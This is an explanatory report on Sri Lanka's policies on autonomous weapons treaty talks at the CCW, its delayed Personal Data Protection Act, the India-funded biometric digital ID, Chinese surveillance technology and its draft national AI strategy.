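# Sri Lanka's policy on artificial intelligence, personal data, online speech and autonomous weapons

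## Background, and the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2026

Sri Lanka, an island republic of some 22 million people in the Indian Ocean, has a patchwork of policies on artificial intelligence and related technologies. The oldest is a diplomatic campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The others are a draft national AI strategy, a data protection law whose main duties have not taken effect, an Online Safety Act that the president has promised to replace, and a planned biometric digital ID.

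Sri Lanka has had four presidents since 2015. Maithripala Sirisena governed from January 2015 to November 2019. Gotabaya Rajapaksa succeeded him and resigned in July 2022 amid mass protests over the country's economic collapse. Parliament chose Ranil Wickremesinghe to serve out the term. In September 2024 voters elected Anura Kumara Dissanayake of the left-wing National People's Power, which won a two-thirds majority in Parliament that November.

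To make a law, the government first publishes a bill in the Gazette, its official journal, and then places it before Parliament. For a short period, any citizen may ask the Supreme Court to review the bill. The court can find that a clause conflicts with the constitution and needs a two-thirds majority, or in some cases a referendum as well, unless Parliament amends it. Once Parliament has passed the bill and the Speaker has certified it, no court may strike it down. Many acts let a minister set the start date by an order in the Gazette, sometimes part by part, so a duty may not take effect until years after Parliament enacts it.

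### The forum in Geneva

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that sets general terms and leaves rules on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, to separate protocols. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the CCW. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

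According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally on the subject in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, as the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament noted, and the group had to report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026. The Netherlands chaired the group and brought successive drafts of the elements, which delegates call the rolling text, to each session.

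### Sri Lanka's position up to 2025

Sri Lanka first played a prominent part in the discussions on autonomous weapons in November 2015, when Ravinatha Aryasinha, then its ambassador in Geneva, chaired the meeting of CCW parties that agreed to hold the third round of expert talks the following April. A chair has to find wording that every delegation will accept, so his role is weak evidence of what Colombo itself wanted. Sri Lanka's position at the April 2016 talks, which took place before the GGE existed, is better evidence. Sri Lanka called there for a legally binding instrument that "regulates" autonomous weapons.

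From 2023 the country also worked through the UN General Assembly, where it was among the main sponsors of the resolutions on LAWS. Sumith Dassanayake, the present ambassador in Geneva, repeated the claim in June 2026, calling Sri Lanka "a main sponsor" of the Assembly's resolution (Dassanayake 2026, *Statement by His Excellency Sumith Dassanayake at the Informal exchanges*). The Assembly decides by vote, and large majorities support the resolutions, with 163 states backing the 2026 text (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions keep the subject on the agenda and can order consultations, but they are not binding.

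The change of government in 2024 had little effect on any of this. On 14 November 2024, the day of Sri Lanka's parliamentary election, Ambassador Himalee Arunatilaka told the CCW parties in Geneva that Sri Lanka attached great importance to the convention as a place to deal with current disarmament issues (Arunatilaka 2024, *Statement by Her Excellency Himalee Arunatilaka*). She stayed in the post until January 2026, well into the new president's term.

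The parties' meeting a year later lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegations set the dates for 2026 but skipped the general debate, which left them little chance to state their positions. Support for moving to negotiations was still growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states that by the end of 2025 had backed negotiations based on the rolling text.

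### March 2026: definitions and exceptions

Dassanayake presented his credentials to the Conference on Disarmament on 19 February 2026, and within two weeks Sri Lanka's delegation was arguing over the rolling text line by line. The delegation accepted the text as a starting point for negotiating a binding instrument "to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems", but asked for changes (Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka to the UN in Geneva, 2026).

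One concerned the definition. The draft described LAWS as systems that select and engage targets, and Sri Lanka wanted to restore the word "identify" before "select". Its reason was that if a machine sifts data far faster than any operator can, the person who is supposed to step in at the selection stage may have nothing left to judge. But each function added to a definition can narrow it, because a weapon might then have to perform all of them without human help to be covered. A manufacturer could load a list of possible targets beforehand and argue that a person had identified them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and some delegations had warned against an overly narrow text. Sri Lanka accepted this concern and asked for a qualifying sentence under which inputs before activation, such as target lists, general target profiles or operating limits, would not take a system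 outside the definition.

Sri Lanka also objected to a sentence that would let states keep, acquire or transfer unlawful systems for training and for developing countermeasures. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines allows something similar, limited to the minimum number necessary. Sri Lanka doubted that this approach would work for autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count mines and watch an army destroy them, but an autonomous weapon depends on software, and "minimum quantity" means little for something that is not always visible or countable. This is one of the stronger arguments in the Sri Lankan record because it is based on a property of the technology rather than a general feeling about machines and killing.

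The delegation also wanted the chair to restore to the text a requirement that the effects of LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Then, on 4 March, it proposed that the rules explicitly "prohibit" systems that are inconsistent with international humanitarian law (IHL) and that states use without human control and judgement. IHL, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions.

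Sri Lanka was also unconvinced by attempts to qualify "human judgement and control" with words like "appropriate". It warned that in a very fast attack, a government could claim that the appropriate amount of human intervention was zero, or have an officer "rubber stamp" what the machine proposed. It wanted active oversight of specific attacks rather than a single authorisation at the start. But it said it was open to other views until the group could agree.

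### June 2026: military AI beyond weapons

Separate talks on military AI in general, most of which does not fire weapons, opened in Geneva in June under General Assembly resolution 80/58, a Dutch and South Korean initiative. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka to the UN in Geneva (2026) noted that Sri Lanka had voted for the resolution. Dassanayake said that decision-support systems (software that recommends targets or courses of action to a commander), cyber capabilities and the integration of AI into nuclear weapons needed broad discussion. He wanted any new rules to build on existing IHL, and asked for capacity-building so that developing countries could participate meaningfully.

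Sri Lanka endorsed coverage of the whole life cycle of military AI, from before design to decommissioning, and asked for human control at every stage. But the next day its delegation argued against reopening the debate on human control in these talks, because the GGE had already done that work and the new process should not duplicate or override it (Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka to the UN in Geneva, *Interventions made by Sri Lanka during the Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The concern is reasonable for a country with a small mission, and a second forum also gives opponents of a treaty another place to divert the issue.

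### August and September 2026: paragraph 25 and "as feasible"

The GGE met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September. The elements were by then in a draft report to the Review Conference, and paragraph 25 described what counts as a LAWS. Sri Lanka's delegation supported the paragraph in its interventions as a "workable definition" and opposed any revision that would weaken it or narrow its scope (Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka to the UN in Geneva, 2026).

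It read paragraph 25 as neutral because the description covers autonomous systems whether they target missiles or people. It therefore argued that a later paragraph had to explicitly and unconditionally ban systems designed to target humans directly. The ban's stated purpose was to prevent "digital dehumanization", the reduction of a person to a data pattern that a machine matches and attacks. The March interventions do not include this demand.

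The next day, the argument turned to paragraph 36, where Sri Lanka wanted the wording "human judgement and control", in that order. It explained that judgement is the reasoning IHL requires of a person, and control is the means of enforcing it. Putting control first, it argued, might reduce the duty to technical supervision. It also opposed the phrase "directly or indirectly", which would let a state count programming done before the mission as control. It similarly objected that if "operational context" in paragraph 37 decided how much control a weapon needs, armies would invoke the context to lower the standard.

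By 3 September the chair had revised the draft, and Sri Lanka now described it as a "minimum standard" and an "optimal result of compromise". Its main remaining complaint was a new phrase in paragraph 36, "as feasible", which it feared would turn a legal duty into an operational preference. Opponents could fairly reply that "feasible" is ordinary language in IHL, since the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions". But Sri Lanka was worried that in a battle fought at machine speed, a commander could call nearly any human check unfeasible. It asked the chair to consider deleting the phrase, and held back comments on certain other revisions "in the spirit of compromise and joining consensus".

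The chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) carried AFP's description of the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. By then, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states that supported negotiations on the basis of the elements, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority of them.

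### The case against a treaty, and Sri Lanka's replies

Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The usual legal argument is that IHL already covers every weapon, including autonomous ones, so a new treaty would either repeat existing duties or forbid systems that could meet them. The United States has also argued for years that autonomy can make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, another motive is that the leading developers want fewer restrictions.

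Sri Lanka accepts IHL as the foundation, but told the GGE on 1 September that the existing frameworks "were not designed for algorithmic warfare" and need to be supplemented with specific, binding operational rules. One reason is that assessing proportionality or recognising a surrender requires reasoning that, in Sri Lanka's view, machines cannot perform. The other is that criminal liability for war crimes depends on what a person intended and knew, so a commander who only supervised a system may be very hard to hold responsible when the algorithm fails.

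A sceptic can accept both points and still dispute the conclusion, arguing that the commander does the weighing before launch, decides that the area and the target type are lawful, and answers for that decision. Much therefore depends on *when* the human has to judge, which is why the words "or indirectly" took up so much of the session. Sri Lanka wavers on this question. In its intervention of 1 September, it calls for real-time control, then acknowledges the "practical aspects" of exercising control in real operations, direct or indirect, and welcomes proposals to bridge the gap. A strict real-time rule would prohibit weapons that go on to attack after losing their radio link, and resistance to jamming is one of the main military reasons for building in autonomy.

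The March and September interventions contain no evidence on whether autonomous weapons are accurate. The proposed ban on systems that target people does not depend on such evidence, because it rests on a moral objection to machines making the decision at all. It would apply even to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. Test results on accuracy will not refute that objection or persuade the people who hold it.

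### The Review Conference of November 2026

Speaking for Sri Lanka at the preparatory committee on 7 September, Dassanayake asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument and said the conference had to move beyond "generic exploratory work programmes" (Colombo Gazette, *Permanent Representative to the United Nations in Geneva, Sumith Dassanayake, calls for*, 2026).

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. Objections over the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Farge, and delegates did much of their work in informal consultations. Sri Lanka spoke in one of these on Tuesday. Dassanayake (2026), in *Remarks by H.E. Sumith Dassanayake, Ambassador and Permanent Representative of Sri Lanka*, asked for a "time-bound mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument" and broadly supported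 a proposal from the conference's Swiss president and Ambassador Elmer Salcedo of Peru. He said the instrument should prohibit systems that operate outside human control, target human beings directly, or do not comply with IHL. He added that after more than ten years of discussion and an agreed set of elements, a mandate for more deliberation was "neither necessary nor productive".

Most states at the meeting supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Accounts of what happened to the wording after that come mostly from Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the detail is hearsay from closed meetings, but both news agencies agree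 with the account on the outcome and on Russia's part in it.

The talks started from a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight, supporters of a treaty moved from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about 2 a.m. the text on screen was an offer to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

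The parties kept the deadline that Dassanayake had asked for on the Tuesday, but not the commitment to negotiate or the prohibitions, and they left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, still saw a "significant achievement", while granting that the glass might be half empty. On Sri Lanka's own terms, the result is hard to count as more than a partial success, since two more years of talks without a commitment to a treaty is close to what its ambassador had called unproductive.

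### From "regulates" to "prohibit"

Sri Lanka appears to have sought the same legal form throughout, but its position on content has hardened. It wanted a binding instrument in both 2016 and November 2026, under different presidents and ambassadors. An instrument that "regulates" might permit every autonomous weapon subject to conditions, whereas in its 2026 statements Sri Lanka wants some of them banned altogether.

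Sri Lanka's 2026 statements differ on which weapons a treaty should prohibit. In its opening remarks in March, the delegation spoke of prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as such. Two days later it proposed prohibiting only systems that violate international humanitarian law and lack human control. In late August it called for a ban on systems that target people, which it repeated in its September and November statements. On 3 September it spoke of "prohibiting and restricting" LAWS. Taken together, the statements are best read as supporting a treaty that bans some systems and limits the rest, and the broader wording from March looks like loose drafting. Such a treaty would also regulate, so the 2026 position is compatible with that of 2016. But saying that Sri Lanka has sought a ban for a decade would overstate its 2016 position.

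### What sponsorship can achieve under consensus

A small state can do a fair amount in this system. It can preside, as Aryasinha did, or co-sponsor a resolution that most states vote for, which shows how isolated the objectors are. It can also propose wording, and it needs only preparation to raise a clear objection such as the one about counting software.

None of this overcomes a veto. In the General Assembly, Sri Lanka's vote counts as much as Russia's. The two are also formally equal under consensus, since either can block an agreement, but blocking only helps a state that is content with no agreement. Sri Lanka wants one, so it gains nothing by refusing a weak text. This partly explains why it voiced its objections in September but did not block consensus.

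The alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Farge noted that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider this, and Løvold argues that they now have no other choice. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way. Sri Lanka later joined both treaties, but the United States and Russia have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the prohibitions Sri Lanka wants, but it would not bind the countries building most of the weapons. In August 2026 Sri Lanka was still asking for negotiations "within the CCW framework", and in its November remarks it looked to a protocol under the same convention. As of December 2026 there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and the current talks run until 2028.

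## The data protection law, the Indian-funded digital ID and Chinese surveillance technology

The Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) is Sri Lanka's main law on the use of personal information. The Speaker certified it on 19 March 2022, in the last months of Gotabaya Rajapaksa's presidency, but in December 2026 its main duties had still not taken effect. Meanwhile the government has been preparing to record the face, fingerprints and irises of every holder of a national identity card, and could begin before those duties apply.

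### Who the Act binds, and on what grounds

The Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022* (2022) places most of its duties on controllers, meaning anyone who decides why and how to process personal data. A controller can be a ministry, a company, a charity or a private person. Processors, such as a firm that hosts a hospital's records, handle data for a controller and have fewer duties. The Act applies to processing in Sri Lanka and to foreign firms that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It does not cover purely household use.

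A controller needs at least one of six grounds to process personal data: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, an emergency, a task in the public interest or under official powers, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. The ground for official powers is wide because those powers can come from "any circular, direction or code issued by the government", so a ministry may need only a circular to process personal data.

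The data protection law sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, which include data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and criminal records, data about children under 16, and biometric data that identify a person. To process such data without consent, the state would usually have to show that a written law or the public interest requires it, that the processing is proportionate, and that specific safeguards are in place.

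Controllers must also use data only for a stated purpose, collect no more than they need, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when the purpose ends. They must assess the likely harm before they extensively profile people or systematically monitor public places or telecommunication networks.

People can ask a controller to give them a copy of their data, correct errors in it and, in certain cases, erase it. They can also withdraw consent and object to some kinds of processing. If the controller refuses, they can appeal to the Data Protection Authority (DPA), the regulator that the Act creates, and then to the Court of Appeal.

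### A loan refused by software

If a bank's software rejects a loan application without any employee taking part, section 18 of the Act lets the applicant ask the bank to review the decision. The section covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", which the Act defines as involving no manual processing. If a clerk confirms the result with a click, the bank could argue that the section does not apply. The wording favours the bank, although a court might see the click as a formality.

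The decision must also have, or be likely to have, an "irreversible and continuous impact" on the applicant's legal rights. A single refusal may well fail this test, since the applicant can try another bank and has no statutory right to credit. A 2025 amendment helped a little by extending the test to constitutional rights, which include equality and non-discrimination, as the Data Protection Authority points out in its *Personal Data Protection Circular No. 01/2026* (2026). An applicant who suspects that the software marks down Tamil surnames would now have a better case, especially against a state-owned bank, because the constitution's fundamental rights mainly restrain the state.

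The exceptions are a bigger obstacle. Applicants have no right to a review if they consented to the automated decision, if a law or the DPA authorises it, or if it is "necessary for entering into" a contract with the bank, such as a loan. An applicant could argue that automation is convenient rather than necessary, because banks lent money for centuries without it. The contract exception also does not apply if the software used special categories of data, such as health records. A bank that relies on an exception must still follow any safeguards the DPA sets in rules, so borrowers may depend more on those rules than on section 18.

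If the right to a review still applies, the bank has a month to reply, or up to three months if it gives reasons. The amendment added this deadline, but it also let controllers refuse a review on the same broad grounds as other requests, including public order and "technical and operational feasibility". The Act does not require a human to carry out the review.

### The regulator and the state

The DPA can inspect records, hold inquiries, and order a controller to stop processing, fix a problem or compensate someone. It can penalise a controller only for disobeying such an order. The maximum penalty is Rs. 10 million (about US$34,000) for each failure to comply, with an additional penalty for repeat offenders. A large bank could easily pay that, and would probably worry more about an order to stop processing.

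The president appoints the DPA's board and its chair, and can remove the chair for stated reasons. The DPA's rules need the minister's approval. President Dissanayake is also Minister of Digital Economy, so the DPA will have to supervise an ID project that belongs to his own ministry.

The police, army and intelligence services have no blanket exemption. Under section 40, any exemption needs a basis in law and must be necessary and proportionate for an aim such as national security or the investigation of crime. This test is demanding, but officials can also rely on provisions that are easier to meet. They can refuse a person's request "having regard to" national security or public order, a provision that does not mention proportionality. They must record their reasons and show them to the DPA if it asks. Police processing in an investigation may also count as lawful if it follows the criminal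 procedure code or another written law.

The amendment weakened this oversight in some respects and strengthened it in others. Controllers no longer have to send the DPA every impact assessment, only those it asks for. The DPA also lost a specific power to order changes to a risky project, or halt it, when a controller consulted it in advance. But Parliament repealed a clause that automatically treated much official processing of sensitive data as having adequate safeguards.

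### Four years of start dates

The original Act required the minister to bring most of its provisions into force within 36 months, by March 2025. The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under Subsection (5) of Section 1* (2023) brought the provisions that create the DPA into force on 17 July 2023. The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of section 1* (2024) did the same for the definitions and the provisions on the DPA's staff and funds from 1 December 2023. The main duties, the rights and the penalties were to follow on 18 March 2025.

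Dissanayake's government withdrew that date on 14 March 2025, four days before it fell due. The ministry responsible argued that the Act needed amending first, that public bodies down to village level lacked people and technical capacity, and that many organisations wanted more time (Ministry of Digital Economy, 2025, *Cabinet nod for Personal Data Protection Amendment Bill*). These difficulties were real, but they had been foreseeable since 2022.

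The withdrawal led to a Supreme Court case. Fernando (2026) reports in *PDPA enforcement to begin within a year from Jan. 2027* that the judges declined to let it proceed because the amendment had since fixed the missed deadline, but they directed the government to act promptly. Fernando dates the hearing to 15 May 2025, but 15 May 2026 is more likely because the amendment became law only in October 2025.

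Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025*, certified on 30 October 2025, removed the deadlines and lets the minister bring each part of the law into force whenever he chooses. It also lets public authorities send personal data abroad if the recipient makes binding commitments, or in listed cases such as consent or the public interest, unless the minister has barred that category of data. Previously, they had to process personal data in Sri Lanka unless the Data Protection Authority (DPA) had cleared the category of data and the minister had approved the destination country. The ministry said it wanted to give the public sector the same choice of technology, including AI systems, as companies have, and the DPA's circular mentions cheaper cloud storage.

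The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026), which Dissanayake signed on 13 July 2026, set 1 January 2027 as the date some of the remaining provisions take effect.

| Provisions | Subject | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Part V | The DPA and its powers | 17 July 2023 |
| Parts VI, VIII, IX and X | DPA staff and funds, rule-making, definitions | 1 December 2023 |
| Sections 2 and 3 | Whom the Act covers, and its priority over other laws | 1 January 2027 |
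| Part I | Grounds and duties for processing | 1 January 2027 |
| Part III | Data protection officers, processors, breaches, impact assessments, transfers abroad | 1 January 2027 |
| Part II | People's rights, including review of automated decisions | No date |
| Part IV | Consent to marketing messages | No date |
| Part VII | Penalties and the limits on exemptions | No date |

The order appeared in the Gazette on 22 July. In a circular dated August, the DPA still told public bodies that the new dates were "expected to be announced soon", apparently because the circular was drafted before the order was published.

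Neelakandan's *Data Protection in Transition* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns clients that organisations will have substantive duties from January, while the statutory rights and the penalty regime will not yet be in force. The bank in the loan example will have to tell applicants that software makes the decision and give them "reasonably meaningful information about the logic involved", because that duty is in Part I. An applicant who dislikes the explanation will not yet be able to demand a review. Section 40, which sets a strict test for exemptions, is in Part VII, which is not in force either.

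The DPA's power to issue directives is already in force, so in theory it could still order a controller to comply. But its inquiries must follow a procedure set by regulation, and in May 2026 the draft regulations had not reached the ministry. The DPA also could not fine anyone who ignored an order.

There is a case for this order, since an office that has never listed the data it holds cannot answer requests for copies. The ministry's secretary, Waruna Sri Dhanapala, told Fernando that the plan was to make the Act operational within a year from January 2027. But the government now has no legal deadline for doing so, and it has already missed or withdrawn earlier ones.

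### The digital ID

The Sri Lanka Unique Digital Identity (SL-UDI) would give each person a single number tied to their face, fingerprints and irises. At enrolment, the system would compare these with existing records to catch anyone registering twice, and then issue the number. A bank, phone company or ministry could later use the system to confirm that a number belongs to the person presenting it. The government is also developing a mobile app, e-Locker, in which people could store credentials and show them as QR codes.

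The system is to run on the Modular Open-Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), free software from an institute in Bangalore that any country can inspect and adapt. The government's Information and Communication Technology Agency (ICTA) says on its page *Sri Lanka Unique Digital Identity (SLUDI) Project* that an Indian company will build the system as "Master System Integrator" and a Sri Lankan company will then run it.

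India is paying for much of the digital ID project on the condition that an Indian firm builds it. Biometric Update reported a grant of about LKR 10.4 billion in *Sri Lanka digital ID launching in Q3 this year* (2026). India's National Institute for Smart Government ran the selection and shortlisted Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Protean, RailTel and Bharat Electronics, according to the Daily FT's *Five Indian firms shortlisted for digital ID project* (2025). RailTel and Bharat Electronics are owned by the Indian state, and Bharat Electronics is mainly a defence manufacturer.

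ICTA's *Invitation for Bids* (2023) had already sought an integrator for the digital ID when Wickremesinghe was president, also with Indian financing. By the end of September 2025, ICTA reported 20% physical progress but had spent Rs. 92 million of an estimated Rs. 14 billion, less than 1%, so the 20% must mostly reflect pilots and planning.

### Bids, delays and an unsigned contract

The bids then came in at more than twice the grant. Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka asks India for more funding* quoted Eranga Weeraratne, the deputy minister for the digital economy, as hoping for "a positive response within two weeks". *Sri Lanka's Digital Identity Project Ready for Launch* (Farzan, 2026) reported that India's High Commissioner, Santosh Jha, said in July 2026 that only procedural steps remained before a formal announcement. In late September the two governments were still discussing the gap.

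On 26 November Jha put India's support at around Rs. 25 billion, the Daily FT reported in *Indian High Commissioner backs SLUDI, startups and AI* (2026). If that means Sri Lankan rupees, as seems likely in a Colombo newspaper, it is about 2.4 times the original grant and close to the amount the bids would require. The figure suggests that India has agreed to pay more, but there is no report of a signed contract as of early December 2026. The Sunday Times had reported that the award was expected by early 2026.

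The launch date has also slipped. According to UNESCAP's *Sri Lanka's National Digital ID initiative to be completed in 2026* (2024), Dissanayake announced in November 2024 that a nationwide ID would be in place within 18 months, which meant by about May 2026. Officials later moved the date to the third quarter of 2026, and then to the third or fourth quarter.

Reports from September 2026 differ on who will get the digital ID first. In *Sri Lanka sets Q4 target for SL-UDI rollout* (2026), Chandrasekera said the first electronic identity cards with SL-UDI numbers would go to 16-year-olds, but later that month, in *Sri Lanka targets year-end digital ID pilot* (2026), described a pilot for government employees. The two may be separate steps. Either way, without an integrator, the first cards can hardly use the full system that the Indian firm is supposed to build, and Weeraratne spoke of starting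 with a "minimum viable product". Hans Wijayasuriya, the president's chief adviser on the digital economy, expected national coverage to take two to three years, according to Counterpoint's *Digital IDs to debut next quarter* (2026). He thought active use by about 30% of the population would be enough to change how services work.

### Who would control the data

The digital ID raises concerns about data sovereignty because India is paying for it, an Indian company will build it, and its database will identify nearly every Sri Lankan adult. If fingerprints leak, people can't replace them as they would a password. Officials say the data will remain under the Sri Lankan government's control, the Sunday Times reported. They can also point to the local operator and to MOSIP's open code.

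The reply addresses part of the concern. A local operator limits long-term dependence on India, but the integrator will supply the data centre hardware, customise the software and deploy the enrolment kits, so its staff could have deep access while they build the system. Open code helps only if someone independent checks the installed version. The contract will need to specify who holds the encryption keys, who can log in from abroad and what happens to the integrator's access at handover. Outsiders cannot verify the assurances in the reply until they can read a signed contract.

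The amended law supports that promise less than the original Act, which would have required a ministry to keep ID data in Sri Lanka by default. Now a ministry would have to do so only if the minister barred biometric ID data from leaving the country. Dissanayake could easily put the officials' promise into law by using that power.

A pilot that enrols people before the end of 2026 would begin before the PDPA's main duties take effect on 1 January 2027. The gap might be only weeks, and because "processing" includes storage, the pilot's records would come under Parts I and III on that date. But as things stand, nobody enrolled in either year could use the Act to see their biometric record, correct a mistake in it or have it erased, and the DPA could not fine the ministry over it. ICTA promises "full compliance" with the PDPA, but the Act's rights and penalties are not yet in force. The government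 could fix this by bringing Part II into force before mass enrolment, and it has time to do so if the integrator is still unsigned.

### Chinese surveillance technology

Public evidence on Chinese surveillance technology in Sri Lanka is thin. It does not establish the supplier, location, date, funding and function all together for any police or city system. Claims of Chinese-supplied camera networks with face recognition are unconfirmed, though such cameras may exist, since police forces seldom publish what they buy.

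There is better evidence of political agreements. In May 2019, about three weeks after suicide bombers killed more than 250 people on Easter Sunday, President Sirisena met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and Xi promised Chinese help with counter-terrorism. Sirisena's office said Xi had also agreed to provide technology for tracing people who spread false information on social media. Neither promise shows what equipment arrived, who made it or whether the police use it.

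Other Chinese involvement is well known but is weaker evidence of surveillance. Huawei and ZTE have supplied equipment to Sri Lankan telephone networks, and a Chinese state company built the Lotus Tower, a 350-metre communications tower in Colombo. Commentators, particularly in India, have suspected that the tower could be used for eavesdropping. A supplier's access to a network can make interception easier, which is a reason to inspect the equipment, but it does not show that anyone is listening.

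The digital ID could make any future camera network more powerful, whoever supplies it. Cameras can identify people only if they have a file of named faces to match against, and SL-UDI would create one for almost the whole adult population. The PDPA's rule against using data for an incompatible purpose would count against such matching, but the provisions on criminal investigations might allow it. From January 2027 the police would have to assess the impact of systematically monitoring public places, though they would not have to publish the assessment. They would also have to consult the DPA where national security or public order is involved.

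## The draft national AI strategy, 2023 to 2026

Section 18 of the PDPA, on automated decisions, is about as close as Sri Lanka has come to legislating on artificial intelligence. Beyond that, the country has a draft strategy, "AI Sri Lanka 2028". A committee wrote it for President Wickremesinghe, and his successor's government took it to public consultation. In mid-2025 that government again listed the "formulation" of a national AI strategy as a task to be done.

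### A committee of volunteers

In April 2023 President Wickremesinghe met experts, academics, executives and officials to discuss the government's approach to AI. The experts wanted a roadmap with specific actions. The president's secretary set up the Committee on Formulating a Strategy for AI (CFSAI) to write one within three or four months, and its 21 members began meeting in mid-June, according to the Sunday Times' *Committee to formulate AI usage begins deliberations*. The chair, Romesh Ranawana, was chief analytics and AI officer at Dialog Axiata, a mobile phone company.

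The committee took about a year. Its white paper of March 2024 described the state of AI in Sri Lanka and outlined a vision. The full draft, the Ministry of Technology's *AI Sri Lanka 2028* (2024), followed in July. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) contributed money and staff. Ranawana wrote in the foreword that UNDP personnel "played a key role in writing the strategy", and a UNDP consultant, Sriganesh Lokanathan, was the penholder.

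Outside help of this kind is normal for a small government, especially one that had recently defaulted on its debt. But when volunteers and UN staff write a strategy, it may not be clear who in the ministries is responsible for carrying it out. The committee listed "lack of buy-in from state institutions" among the threats to its plan.

### What the Cabinet approved, and how much money there was

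Weerasinghe reported in *New National Artificial Intelligence Strategy aligns with national and international best practices* that the government "launched" the strategy at the end of August 2024 and that the committee's text was handed to Wickremesinghe. Ranawana had recommended several months of public consultation before the government adopted anything, and the main consultation event took place on 9 January 2025, under a new president. This sequence is hard to reconcile with claims that the Cabinet approved the strategy in August 2024.

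Sri Lanka's Ministry of Digital Economy states in its *Performance Report 2024* (2026) that Cabinet approved the National Digital Economy Strategy, a separate document from the AI strategy, on 25 March 2024. The ministry says the country "has introduced" the AI strategy. If ministers did make a decision on the AI strategy in August, they probably approved a draft for consultation.

The committee wrote that the government had allocated Rs. 1.5 billion (about US$5 million) for AI-related activities in the 2024 budget, while Weerasinghe reported Rs. 1 billion for the strategy. The higher figure is the better one for the total because it comes from the government's own document. The lower one may be the strategy's share of that total, or a mistake. An allocation permits spending but doesn't show that the money was spent. The ministry's table of its main projects for 2024 contains no AI project,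 although another office may have held the money.

### The country the committee described

The committee acknowledged Sri Lanka's weaknesses. It cited a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights that put the country 95th of 193 for government AI readiness in 2023. That was ten places higher than the year before, mainly because the government had indicated it would write an AI strategy. The country ranked 99th for human capital. A 2021 study ranked it last of 15 South and East Asian economies for publishing key datasets in usable form, and the government's open data portal had fallen into disuse. The government's cloud service had frequent outages, and skilled engineers were emigrating.

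The committee listed technically competent workers, competitive software companies and "comprehensive data protection legislation" among the strengths. The last description was overstated, since the PDPA's main duties had not yet taken effect.

Seven principles guide the draft. AI should be inclusive and responsible, trustworthy and transparent, and centred on people. Policy should focus on adoption and impact, adapt as the technology changes, encourage collaboration at home and abroad, and be sustainable. Most national strategies contain similar principles, but the committee unusually treated adoption as a principle in its own right, and it shapes much of the rest.

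### Foundations and quick wins

The committee wanted to build five foundations: data, skills, infrastructure, research and public awareness. Each government body would appoint a data officer, and the state would revive the open data portal. Officials would negotiate bulk credits with foreign cloud companies for agencies, universities and start-ups. This is much cheaper than building a data centre. Researchers would get money for open Sinhala and Tamil datasets, because AI systems work poorly in languages with little digital text. Every public employee would have to take a course on the ethics of data and AI.

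Under the draft strategy, the government would look for projects that could bring quick benefits in healthcare, education, agriculture, transport and other public services. Agencies would start with a basic working version of a system and improve it as they learned. One annex describes planned chatbots that would answer questions about government services, especially for people in rural areas. For businesses, the committee proposed start-up grants, tax concessions, help for small firms and incentives for foreign AI companies to open offices.

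The main text has few firm targets. It calls for a 50% increase in AI professionals but gives no baseline or date. It also expresses the hope that Sri Lanka will become "a global leader in AI research", which is hard to take seriously because the same document says the country has contributed little to the field. An annex lists preliminary targets for a future body to revise. Apart from the 2024 allocation, the main text gives no cost for the plan.

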